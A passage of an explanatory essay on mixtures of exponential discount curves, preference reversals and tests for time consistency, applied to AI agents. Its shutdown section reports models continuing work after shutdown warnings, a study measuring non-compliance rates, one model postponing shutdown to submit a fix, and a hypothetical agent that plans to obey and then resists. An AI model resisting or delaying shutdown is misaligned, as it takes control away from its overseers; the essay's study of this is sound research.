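# Mixtures of Exponential Discounts in AI Agents: Time Preference, Preference Reversals and Shutdown

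## Time discounting, preference reversals and why they bear on AI agents

Time discounting means giving a future reward less weight than the same reward now. Economists use it to describe how people save, borrow and put off unpleasant jobs. Computer scientists build it into the training of many AI agents, which are programs that choose actions to pursue a goal. The weight an agent gives to later rewards affects how long it will wait for something better and whether it will still prefer its plan when the time comes to act. It may also affect what the agent does when somebody tells it to stop.

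Some agents weight the future as if they were averaging several discounters, some patient and others not. These mixtures can make an agent inconsistent, so that it plans one thing and later does another, though they are less inconsistent than their reputation suggests. When the inconsistency does occur, it can make the agent either more or less inclined to accept shutdown.

### Reward, delay and the discount function

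A reward is anything an agent acts as if it values, measured on a numerical scale, such as money for a person in an experiment or points for a game-playing program. The delay is the time from now until the reward arrives. The discount function, D(t), is the weight the agent gives now to one unit of reward at delay t, with D(0) = 1. A reward of size r at delay t is worth r × D(t) now, and an agent choosing between two rewards takes the one with the larger product. In the standard model, the value of a stream of rewards is the sum of these products.

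An agent may give a later outcome low weight for many reasons. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including doubt that it will happen, and "time preference" for the narrower preference for having things sooner. The distinction is sensible, but it is often hard to draw from an agent's choices alone.

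Four forms of D(t) come up repeatedly.

The exponential form is D(t) = γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay removes the same proportion of the remaining value. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions one justification, which is that the agent may have a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step and not care what happens afterwards. That chance is an example of a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a future reward is lost.

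The hyperbolic discount function is D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means a more impatient agent. It falls steeply at first and then flattens. Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur proposed it in the 1980s to fit experimental data.

The quasi-hyperbolic form, which goes back to Phelps and Pollak in 1968, is a cruder version of the same idea. An immediate reward keeps its full weight, and a reward delayed by t periods is weighted by β × δ^t. The factor β, which is below 1, reduces the weight of every delayed reward by the same proportion, and δ is an ordinary discount factor applied once for each period of delay.

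The shifted power law, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)^p, adds an exponent, p, to the hyperbolic discount function. Hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that their sum over an endless future is infinite, which is a problem for an agent that might run forever. Setting p above 1 makes the sum finite.

With the parameters in the table, all four forms halve the value of a reward delayed by one step, so any differences at longer delays come from the shapes of their curves.

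| Form | D(1) | D(2) | D(5) | D(10) | Share of value kept from step 10 to step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 50% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 92% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.556, δ = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 90% |
| Shifted power law, k = 0.414, p = 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 86% |

The last column matters most for what follows. For the exponential agent, one more step of waiting halves the value, whether the step comes now or much later. For the other three agents, an extra step reduces the value a lot now but very little ten steps from now.

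### How a preference reverses

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example using the hyperbolic form with k = 1 and delays in days. An agent will have to choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is one day away and worth 16 × 1/2 = 8, while the 30 is two days away and worth 30 × 1/3 = 10, so the agent prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is available immediately and worth 16, while the 30 is one day away and worth 30 × 1/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

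Only a day has passed. The agent has learned nothing new, and the rewards are the same size. This is a preference reversal, a change in the ranking of two dated outcomes caused only by their coming nearer. An agent whose later preferences always agree with its earlier plans is time-consistent. An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 facing the same choice values the rewards at 8 and 7.5 on Monday, then at 16 and 15 on Tuesday. Because both values double, their ranking can't change.

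People show the pattern too. Frederick and colleagues report that someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days and yet prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. In an early study, Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which imply average annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. But Daniel Read found roughly equal discount rates across three successive eight-month intervals, so part of the apparent decline may come from the length of the interval people are asked about.

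Another problem, which applies to machines as much as to people, is that most of these experiments ask all their questions on one day. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out that a reversal involves choices at two different times, and someone who says today that they would wait the extra week next year may still choose to wait when the time comes. It also cites the few experiments that questioned people again later, in which many of those who switched had shown no sign of it in their first set of answers. A curve that isn't exponential is therefore a warning that reversals may happen, but observing one requires asking again later.

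Preference reversals can also favour the later reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next, and ignores all later ones. It can collect a reward at any step, and the reward grows a little with each step it waits, such as from 2/3 at the second step to 3/4 at the third. At the first step, the agent plans to collect at the second. But at the second step it also counts the third step's larger reward, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting forever without collecting anything.

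### Where the exponential form came from

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the exponential model in 1937, in a short article on a different problem. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that he wanted to measure how much satisfaction people get from income, and that he meant to do so by observing how they spread their spending over time. He wrote that it was "completely arbitrary" to assume that a person maximises a discounted sum of this kind, an objection to the whole idea of maximising such a sum, of which the exponential curve was one part. Economists adopted the model anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest.

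The better argument for it came almost two decades later. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best possible plan today, and stays free to reconsider, will carry it out. In general the answer is no. Among discounting rules that depend only on delay, only the exponential one is time-consistent. (Giving all dates equal weight also passes, as the limiting case where γ is 1.)

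Suppose two rewards lie one step apart, the nearer one at delay t. Their ranking depends on their sizes and on the discount ratio D(t+1)/D(t). If this ratio changes as time passes and t shrinks, the ranking flips for any pair whose size ratio, nearer reward over later, lies between the old and new discount ratios. In the Monday example, the discount ratio falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the size ratio is 16/30, or about 0.53. Only exponential discounting keeps the discount ratio constant, so only it rules out a flip for every pair.

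After this, economists came to treat the exponential form as the rational way to discount, though Samuelson had never claimed that it was. But exponential discounting is uniquely consistent only when the rule depends on delay alone. Strotz distinguishes delay from calendar date with the example of a drinker who may value champagne more on September 26 because it is their birthday. This extra value doesn't change as the date approaches. If weights can depend on the date or the agent's age, other rules can also be consistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent stays consistent so long as its weights on the remaining dates are always proportional to the weights it gave those dates at the start. An agent that knows it will stop at step 100, and counts every reward before then equally, meets this condition even though its discount curve is far from exponential.

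A person can also discount exponentially every day and still be inconsistent. Frederick and colleagues point out that this happens when the discount rate changes from one day to the next.

### From people to AI agents

In reinforcement learning, a program acts one step at a time, receives a reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The designer usually chooses a discount factor, which makes the weight on a reward fall exponentially with its delay.

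A language model is a program trained to predict text. Developers train it further to follow instructions, and it can work as an agent once they connect it to tools such as a command line.

Neither description settles what time preference the finished agent has. The useful notion is effective time preference, the discount function that best describes an agent's choices, whether or not anything inside the agent computes it. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) similarly infer a weight for each delay from choices between dated rewards. They treat it as an open question whether the hyperbolic curves that fit people also fit language models. They also found that the models' preferences shifted from one context to another, so there may be no single discount function that describes some agents.

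Miller and Yampolskiy think a very capable AI agent could well be inconsistent over time. Its preferences might emerge unpredictably from its code or come from human preferences that are themselves inconsistent, or its programmers might pick an inconsistent rule. They call inconsistency almost certain in the unpredictable case, because most possible ways of discounting produce it. That argument seems weak, because training may not be equally likely to produce every discount curve, and designers start with the exponential one more often than not.

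### Shutdown and commitment

Time preference matters for safety largely because of the shutdown problem. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) defines this as the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. His theorems suggest that the problem is hard, and that it gets harder as agents become more patient. An earlier formulation, by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, had more requirements, including that the agent not deceive its programmers and that it tend to repair broken safety measures. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent about to do something catastrophic perhaps ought to encourage it.

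Thorstad also doubts that we can infer much about catastrophes from the evidence so far. In the best-known experiment, several leading models kept working on maths problems after a warning that a shutdown was coming. When other researchers told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the models stopped resisting.

Ordinary disobedience occurs at low rates. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models could check whether each request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest single failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that the request was genuine and still put off stopping because it had finished its fix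 but not yet submitted it.

The figures give little support to the idea that discounting explains this disobedience, with the agent unwilling to give up a reward that is close. On the first set of tasks, disobedience rose from 0.3% near the start of the session to 1.2% near the end, but on the second it peaked around the middle and then fell to 1.9%. Biyani and colleagues also warn that position in a conversation doesn't measure elapsed time or work completed, and that an agent's stated reason may not be what drove it. Timing seems to matter, but how it matters depends on what the agent stands to gain or lose, and when.

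Commitments raise a similar difficulty. They include promises, agreements and long plans. In a promise, an agent tells someone what it will do later. In an agreement, each side acts expecting the other to act too. In a long plan, an agent that stops early may let down only its earlier self. In all three, the agent decides at one time and has to act at another, and its preferences can reverse in between.

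### Four questions about a particular agent

Anyone judging a particular agent has four questions to answer, and the order matters because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary.

1. Is the agent's discount curve a mixture of exponentials, that is, an average of exponential curves with non-negative weights that sum to one? Take half of a curve with discount factor 0.9 and half of one with 0.5. The result keeps 70% of a reward's value over the first step and about 76% over the second, and the share goes on rising towards 90%, because the impatient half soon counts for almost nothing. A hyperbola is a mixture as well (in 1998 Peter Sozou derived it from uncertainty about a hazard rate).

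2. Do the weights in the mixture stay fixed? With fixed weights the average starts afresh at every moment, only the delay from now matters, and Strotz's result applies in full. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, study a government in this position: its discount function is a mixture of two exponentials, and its successors will want to depart from its plans. With updated weights, the mixture shifts towards the slower discounters as time passes, much as an agent that keeps surviving should come to think its surroundings safer than it had feared. If the shift follows the rules of probability, the agent's later preferences agree with its earlier plans, and there is no reversal for it to handle.

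3. If there are reversals, how does the agent handle them? A naive agent doesn't foresee them and keeps making plans it will drop. A sophisticated one foresees them and plans around them, perhaps by removing its own later options. A resolute one keeps to its first plan even after its preferences have turned against it.

4. When do the costs and benefits of accepting shutdown fall? Go back to the agent with 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, and suppose an order to shut down arrives on Tuesday. If the 16 is the reward for finishing its task and the 30 is what it gains by having obeyed, then on Monday it means to obey and on Tuesday it resists. Swap the two, so that obeying pays 16 at once and staying on pays 30 a day later, and the same agent plans on Monday to resist and on Tuesday lets itself be switched off.

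## Testing whether a discount curve is a mixture of exponentials

The first of these four questions has an exact answer, at least for a curve known perfectly. Written out, a mixture of exponentials is

D(t) = w₁γ₁^t + w₂γ₂^t + w₃γ₃^t + …

with one discount factor γ and one weight w for each discounter. (With a continuous spread of discount factors, the sum becomes an integral.) There is no need to find the weights in order to learn whether they exist, because the way the curve bends is enough.

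### The shape that every mixture shares

A single exponential discounter has the discount function e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate and e^(−r) is the discount factor. A rate of 0 means no discounting, and a high rate means great impatience. The curve slopes downwards and flattens with delay. Each differentiation multiplies the function by −r, so successive derivatives alternate in sign. Averaging curves with non-negative weights averages their derivatives too, so the derivatives of every mixture follow the same sign pattern.

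Sergei Bernstein proved in 1928 that the reverse also holds. Tan, Wei and Zhou (2018) restate his theorem for discount functions in *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules*. A discount curve that starts at 1 is a mixture of exponentials exactly when it is continuous from delay 0 onwards, is smooth at every later delay, and has derivatives that alternate in sign forever.

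The lecture notes *Special Functions from a Complex Viewpoint* (2025) give a short proof. It uses Taylor's formula to rebuild the nearer part of the curve from its derivatives at a very distant delay. Because the derivatives alternate in sign, every term is positive, so the terms can't cancel and each stays bounded as the distant delay goes to infinity. If the curve falls to zero, only the remainder term is left in this limit. The remainder is an average, with non-negative weights that sum to one, of curves of the form (1 − rt/n)^(n−1), each set to zero from the point where the bracket reaches zero. As n grows, these curves approach e^(−rt), so the discount curve is an average of exponentials. If the curve levels off above zero, the mixture also has some weight on γ = 1, which means no discounting.

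Many AI agents act in whole steps, so their discount curves have no derivatives. Felix Hausdorff handled this case in the early 1920s by using differences. The first difference, D(n) − D(n+1), is the value lost by waiting one more step. The second difference is one first difference minus the next, and so on. For a single exponential, the m-th difference at delay n is γ^n(1 − γ)^m, which can't be negative. Salazar (2026), in *Determinacy Witnesses in the Completely Monotone–Stieltjes–Bernstein Hierarchy*, writes the m-th difference of any mixture as the average of these terms, so it can't be negative either. Hausdorff proved the converse, that if D(0) = 1 and no difference of any order is negative, the sequence is a mixture.

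His result can be proved by building the weights from the differences. For each whole number j from 0 to N, the discount factor j/N gets a weight equal to the (N − j)-th difference at delay j, multiplied by the number of ways of choosing j things from N. These weights are non-negative by assumption and sum to D(0) = 1, and the mixture they define approaches the original curve as N grows.

For the hyperbolic values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and N = 2, the discount factors 0, 1/2 and 1 each get a weight of 1/3. The mixture has the right value at delay 1 but gives 0.417 at delay 2 instead of 0.333. With eleven discount factors, the value at delay 2 is 0.35, and with 101 it is 0.335. The weights are equal every time, so the hyperbola 1/(1 + t) is the equally weighted average of the exponential curves for all discount factors from 0 to 1.

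### The weights behind the common curves

For the general hyperbola, 1/(1 + kt), it is easier to spread the weights over discount rates. Wei (2016), in *Weighted Discounting, Time Inconsistent Stopping and Their Applications*, gives the rate r the density (1/k)e^(−r/k), which is an exponential distribution with mean k. The average of e^(−rt) under this density is (1/k) divided by (t + 1/k), which simplifies to 1/(1 + kt). (Sozou's derivation from an uncertain hazard rate uses the same density.)

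The shifted power law, 1/(1 + kt)^p, which economists call the generalised hyperbola, is instead a mixture whose rates follow a gamma distribution. The density is r^(p−1)e^(−r/k), divided by a constant that makes it integrate to one. When p = 1, this is the exponential density again. When p is above 1, the density drops to zero as r approaches 0, so the mixture contains few extremely patient discounters. This keeps the total value of an endless steady stream of rewards finite. A discounter with rate r values a stream of one reward per unit of time at 1/r, which grows without limit as r approaches 0, and the plain hyperbola (p = 1) gives these low rates enough weight to make the total infinite. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that p above 1 is enough for a finite total whenever the rewards are bounded.

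The quasi-hyperbolic form is a mixture of two exponentials, with weight β on the discount factor δ and weight 1 − β on a discount factor of 0, under which only immediate rewards count. At delay 0 the mixture equals 1 (taking 0^0 as 1), and at every later delay t it equals βδ^t. With the values used earlier, β = 0.556 and δ = 0.9, the discount factor of 0 has a weight of 0.444.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a mixture of exponentials only when time is measured in whole steps. In continuous time, the curve would have to jump down immediately after delay 0, and by Bernstein's theorem a mixture can't have jumps. *Complete monotonicity and bernstein properties of functions are characterized by their restriction* (2015) gives the extra condition a sequence must meet to extend to a continuous-time mixture, which is equivalent to putting no weight on a discount factor of 0. The usual continuous-time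 version of quasi-hyperbolic discounting avoids the jump because the extra impatience fades quickly instead of vanishing at once, and Wei counts this version as a mixture.

The pure power law, t^(−a), is trickier because its derivatives do alternate in sign, but it goes to infinity as the delay approaches 0, so it can't satisfy D(0) = 1. *Trace inequalities for completely monotone functions and Bernstein functions* (2011) gives its weights, which are proportional to r^(a−1) and have an infinite total. Replacing t with 1 + t fixes this by multiplying the weight on each rate r by e^(−r), which makes the weights on very impatient discounters tiny and brings the total to one. Merkle (2012) notes in *Completely monotone functions* that the weights total one exactly when the curve approaches 1 as the delay approaches 0. Someone who fits a power law only to delays of one step or more could easily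 miss the problem at delay 0.

| Form | D(t) | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^t | All on γ |
| Two exponentials | wγ₁^t + (1 − w)γ₂^t | w on γ₁, 1 − w on γ₂ |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) | Exponential density over rates, mean k |
| Generalised hyperbola | 1/(1 + kt)^p | Gamma density over rates, shape p, mean pk |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, in whole steps | 1 at delay 0, then βδ^t | β on δ, 1 − β on 0 |
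| Rates spread evenly from a to b | (e^(−at) − e^(−bt)) / ((b − a)t) | Equal density on every rate from a to b |
| Constant absolute decreasing impatience | e^(e^(−ct) − 1) | Poisson weights on rates 0, c, 2c, 3c, … |
| Constant sensitivity | e^(−at^k) | Exist only if k is at most 1 |
| Pure power | t^(−a) | Total is infinite, so not a mixture |
| Hard cut-off | 1 up to a deadline, then 0 | Not a mixture |

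Two of these entries differ from the literature. Wei suspected that constant absolute decreasing impatience might have no convenient weights, but expanding the outer exponential as a power series gives them for the version in the table: about 0.37 on a rate of 0, 0.37 on c, 0.18 on 2c, and so on. Tan and colleagues list constant sensitivity as a mixture for every positive k. But with k = 2 and a suitable a, the curve's values at delays 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 1/2 and 1/16. It falls by a larger proportion in the second period than in the first, which is impossible for a mixture of exponentials.

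*Irreversible investment under weighted discounting* (2024) gives a similar list, and Wei suggests that the class contains "all commonly used discount functions". That may be true in economics, but it is a less safe assumption for AI agents, which often have a fixed number of steps.

### Running the test on measured values

In practice, an evaluator applies the test to a short list of discount values, perhaps found by asking the agent how large a delayed reward must be to match an immediate one.

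1. Take D at equally spaced delays, starting from 0, and scale the values so that D(0) = 1. The gap can be any length. A mixture sampled every five steps is still a mixture, with each γ replaced by γ^5.
2. Compute the first differences, then the differences of those, until one number remains. A negative entry anywhere rules out a mixture.
3. Compute the ratio D(n+1)/D(n) for each n. It must never fall as n grows.
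4. Do the same with the first differences, dividing each by the one before. These ratios must never fall either.

The values 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 pass.

| | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(n) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| First difference | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 | |
| Second difference | 1/3 | 1/12 | | |
| Third difference | 1/4 | | | |
| D(n+1)/D(n) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | |

All the differences are positive and the ratio rises throughout. The ratios of the first differences are 1/3 and 1/2, which also rise.

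The ratio can't fall in a mixture because it is an average of the discounters' discount factors, weighted by their shares of the remaining value. At delay n, each share is proportional to wγ^n, so the weight shifts towards the patient discounters as n grows. Wei proves the continuous version, in which the mixture's discount rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the discounters' rates, weighted by their shares at that delay. The rate is therefore constant only if there is a single discounter.

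On a short list of values, the ratio test can catch failures that the differences miss. The values 1, 0.5, 0.2 have first differences of 0.5 and 0.3 and a second difference of 0.2, all positive, but the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A curve can also pass the ratio test and fail the differences. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) builds curves that pass the ratio test by multiplying together simpler ones, each of which falls exponentially up to some delay and is flat from then on. One such curve is 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4. Its ratios are 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1, and none of its first, second or third differences is negative, but its fourth difference is −1/4. Step 4 would have caught the failure one measurement earlier, because the ratio of the first differences, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, falls from 1/2 to 0. The curve fails because a mixture that stops falling can contain only the discount factors 0 and 1, so it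 would have been flat from delay 1.

For four positive values, these steps are enough to determine whether some mixture passes through them. Longer lists need a stronger check, which is given in an appendix to the physics paper *Absence of Entanglement Growth in Dicke Superradiance* (2025). The check uses two square matrices, with rows i and columns j numbered from 0. If the last delay, N, is even, the first matrix has entries D(i+j), with i and j running up to N/2, and the second has entries D(i+j+1) − D(i+j+2), with i and j running up to N/2 − 1. If N is odd, the entries are D(i+j+1) in one matrix and D(i+j) − D(i+j+1) in the other, with i and j running up to (N − 1)/2 in both. A mixture fits the values if and only if neither matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Passing the check shows that some mixture goes through the measured points, but the agent's curve could still depart from it at longer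 delays.

Measurement error is a bigger practical problem. If D(1) is 0.5 and D(2) is 0.3, a mixture must have D(3) between 0.18 and 0.22, which is a narrow range for values inferred from choices. High-order differences are worse because they combine the errors in many values. With an independent error of 0.02 in each measurement, the sixth difference has an error of about 0.6, while its true value for the hyperbola at delay 0 is only 0.14. So it makes sense to rely on low-order differences, or to fit the best non-negative mixture over a fine grid of discount factors and check whether the remaining error is larger than noise can explain.

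An evaluator can also test the second difference without estimating D. Wei asks the reader to imagine two payments of $1,000, one due in two days and the other in two years, and to choose one to postpone by 100 days. Under a mixture, postponing the later payment never loses more value than postponing the earlier one. Similarly, an evaluator can offer an agent a choice between one unit now plus one at delay 2, and two units at delay 1. If the agent adds up the values of separate rewards and discounts by a mixture, it values the first option at least as highly as the second. For an agent that adds values this way, a clear preference for the second option would therefore be enough to rule out a mixture.

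### Deadlines, rising impatience and negative weights

Lattimore and Hutter's agent that never collects its reward has the preference that this question tests for. Its values are 1, 1, 0, so the first differences (each value minus the next) are 0 and 1, and the second difference is −1. Any discount curve that drops to zero after a deadline also fails the test, however distant the deadline. If a mixture gives zero weight to a reward at some positive delay, every discount factor in it must be 0, so it gives no weight to any delayed reward.

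A curve with rising impatience fails the test for a more general reason. Its ratio D(n+1)/D(n) falls with delay, so the agent is more reluctant to wait an extra step in the distant future than it is now. In a mixture, the shares shift towards the more patient discounters as the delay grows, so the ratio never falls.

Failing the test doesn't show that an agent is inconsistent. The agent that knows it will stop at step 100 also fails, but it keeps to its plans because its deadline stays at step 100 as time passes.

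Allowing negative weights makes the test useless, because any finite list of values can then be fitted. For example, weights of −2, 4 and −1 on the discount factors 0, 1/2 and 1 give the values 1, 1 and 0 at delays 0, 1 and 2. But the same formula gives −0.5 at delay 3, so the agent would give something up to avoid a reward at that delay. *Ten Lectures on the Moment Problem* (Schmüdgen, 2020) makes the general point that every set of values has a representation if negative weights are allowed.

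Negative weights can arise naturally, though. Suppose an agent loses its future rewards only after two failures in sequence. The first has a 10% chance of happening at each step. Once it has happened, the second has a 20% chance at each later step. The chance that a reward survives to delay t is 2 × 0.9^t − 0.8^t, which is 1, 1, 0.98 and 0.946 at delays 0 to 3. The second difference at delay 0 is −0.02, so an agent that discounted by this chance would fail the test. According to Salazar's account of the theory, only one set of weights, positive or negative, fits a complete curve, so choosing different discount factors can't remove the negative weight, and the curve isn't a mixture.

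### Why choices don't reveal the weights

A complete discount curve determines the weights of its mixture, but measurements cover only part of the curve. Over a limited range, a mixture of a few exponentials can closely match a hyperbola. For example, a mixture with half its weight on a discount factor of 0.211 and half on 0.789 matches 1/(1 + t) exactly at delays 0, 1, 2 and 3. A mixture of three discount factors, 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887, with weights of 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18, matches it exactly at every whole-number delay from 0 to 5.

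| Delay | Hyperbola, 1/(1 + t) | Two discounters | Three discounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.153 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.084 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.020 | less than 0.001 | 0.001 |

The copies fall below the hyperbola at long delays because each has a most patient discounter, and once the others have faded the curve is exponential. A hyperbola includes discounters with rates arbitrarily close to 0, so ever more patient ones dominate at longer delays. But an evaluator with only the four values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 cannot tell whether the agent has two discount factors or infinitely many, even if the measurements are perfect.

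Measuring a discount curve at more delays helps only if the delays are well chosen. According to Merkle, two mixtures that agree at every delay in an infinite list must agree everywhere if the sum of one over each delay is infinite. The whole-number delays 1, 2, 3 and so on meet this condition. Delays that double each time, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, don't, and two different mixtures can agree at all of them. This is an easy mistake to make, because doubling is a natural way to cover a long range with few measurements.

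Small errors in the data make it much harder to recover the individual exponentials in a mixture. In his 1956 book *Applied Analysis*, the mathematician Cornelius Lanczos added together three exponential curves with rates of 1, 3 and 5, and recorded the total at 24 points to two decimal places. He then showed that only two exponentials, with rates of about 1.58 and 4.45, fitted the numbers about as well as their precision allowed. This can happen because exponential curves with similar rates look alike, so a large change in their weights may hardly change the total. Choices between rewards are usually noisier than Lanczos's data, so estimates of an agent's individual discount factors are very unreliable. The overall discount curve within the measured range is much easier to estimate.

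Even if a set of weights fits an agent's discount curve perfectly, that doesn't show that the agent contains many discounters. One program can calculate 1/(1 + kt) directly, while another stores separate estimates for several discount factors and averages them, which is roughly how Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) approximated the same curve in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. If both programs are accurate, they will make the same choices between dated rewards. *Weighted discounting*, by Ebert, Wei and Zhou, uses one class of functions for groups that disagree about the discount rate, individuals unsure which rate to use and people biased towards the present. The components needn't be exponential either, since Wei points out that an average of hyperbolic discounters is also a mixture of exponentials. Finding out how an agent computes its preferences would require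 examining its internal workings, but the effective curve is usually enough to predict its choices.

### A mostly impatient mixture

The example from here on is a mixture with weight 0.9 on a discount factor of 0.5 and weight 0.1 on a discount factor of 0.999. The first component discounts very steeply and the second hardly at all. The mixture's value after one step is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.999, or about 0.55.

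| Delay | D(t) | Share of D(t) from the patient part | Share of value kept over the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 55% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 18% | 59% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 47% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 78% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.09 | almost 100% | 99.9% |

The patient part overtakes the impatient part shortly after delay 3, and by delay 10 it makes up almost all of the curve. For the same reason, the economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that someone unsure about the right discount rate should discount the far future at the lowest rate they think possible. Even if higher rates are much more likely, their contributions shrink until only the lowest rate matters.

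This limit depends on the components being exponential. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) mixes three equally weighted hyperbolic discounters, with k equal to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. At each delay, a single hyperbola matches the mixture. Its k starts at 0.02 and falls towards 0.0164, the harmonic mean of the three, rather than 0.01. At long delays all three hyperbolas shrink in the same proportion, so the mixture never converges to the most patient one.

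In the 0.5 and 0.999 mixture, it is easy to miss that the patient part dominates at long delays. An evaluator who measured only the first step would find a discount factor of 0.55 and expect the agent to value a reward at delay 10 at about 0.003. The actual value is 0.10, about forty times higher. If the agent receives one unit of reward at every step forever, the impatient part contributes 1.8 to the total value and the patient part contributes 100, even though the patient part has only a ninth of the impatient part's weight.

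## Telling whether a mixture will produce preference reversals

A discount curve describes an agent's preferences at one moment, so two agents with the same hyperbolic curve on Monday can choose differently on Tuesday if only one of them has changed the weights in its mixture. Whether the weights should change depends on what they represent.

### Learning from survival

In Sozou's 1998 derivation of hyperbolic discounting, an agent discounts only because a future reward may disappear before it arrives. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of a rival raiding an animal's food store and a borrower defaulting on a loan. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the reward survives to delay t with probability e^(−λt), so the agent should discount exponentially at rate λ.

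Sozou's agent knows that the hazard rate is constant but not how high it is. It therefore averages the exponential discount functions for the possible rates, weighting each by the probability of its rate. If those probabilities follow an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is proportional to e^(−λ/k), the average is the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt). The calculation is the same as in the previous section, but here the weights are the agent's beliefs, and k is the hazard rate it expects at the start.

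If the reward is still there after time s, the agent should consider a high hazard rate less likely than before, since a high rate would probably have destroyed the reward by then. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hazard rate λ by e^(−λs), the chance of the reward lasting that long at that rate, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the initial beliefs are exponential with mean k, they are proportional to e^(−λ/k). Multiplying by e^(−λs) gives e^(−λ(1+ks)/k), so the new beliefs are also exponential, with the smaller mean k/(1 + ks). Schultheis and colleagues give the more general result for gamma-distributed beliefs, which produce the shifted power law. With exponent p, the expected hazard rate after time s is pk/(1 + ks).

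The new discount function is the chance of lasting a further t, given survival to s:

D(s+t)/D(s) = (1 + ks)/(1 + ks + kt) = 1/(1 + k′t), where k′ = k/(1 + ks).

The curve is still a hyperbola, but it discounts delay less steeply. If k starts at 1 per day, it falls to 1/2 after one day and 1/10 after nine.

The same thing happens to any mixture. Each step of survival multiplies the weight on a discount factor γ by γ, and rescaling makes the weights sum to one again. In the mostly impatient mixture, with weight 0.9 on 0.5 and 0.1 on 0.999, the weight on the patient part rises from 10% to 47% after three steps and to 99% after ten. These percentages equal the patient part's initial shares of D(3) and D(10). With fixed weights, the patient part would have 10% of the weight at every choice.

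Quasi-hyperbolic discounting puts weight 1 − β on a discount factor of 0. If an agent updated its weights on having survived, a single step would remove that weight, so the agent would show its special preference for immediate rewards only at its first step.

### The condition for consistency

The theorem of Lattimore and Hutter about proportional weights covers both cases. Write d(k, t) for the weight an agent gives, at step k, to a reward that arrives on date t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number a(k) such that

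d(k, t) = a(k) × d(1, t) for every date t from k onwards.

This condition is enough to rule out preference reversals. The value of a plan at step k is the sum of the expected rewards at the remaining dates, each multiplied by its weight. If every weight is a(k) times the original one, the value of every plan is a(k) times what it would have been under the original weights. Since a(k) is positive, the same plan still has the highest value, so the agent still wants to do what it planned.

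The proof that the condition is necessary uses an environment with only two rewards, on different dates, where the agent must choose one. The rewards are sized so that the agent is indifferent at the start. A consistent agent must still be indifferent at step k, which is possible only if the ratio of the weights on the two dates hasn't changed. Applying this to every pair of dates shows that a single multiplier converts the old weights into the new ones.

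If a mixture's weights are updated, its weight after s steps on a reward at a further delay t is D(s+t)/D(s). This is the original weight on that date divided by D(s). Since D(s) is the same for every date, the agent's preferences never reverse, whatever mixture it started with.

With fixed weights, only a single exponential meets the condition, as Strotz found. So any agent with a mixture of two or more discount factors will rank some pair of rewards one way now and the other way later.

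Miller and Yampolskiy's choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday shows the difference. Their agent starts with k = 1. If it updates, surviving Monday lowers k to 1/2, so on Tuesday it values Wednesday's 30 at 30/(1 + 1/2) = 20.

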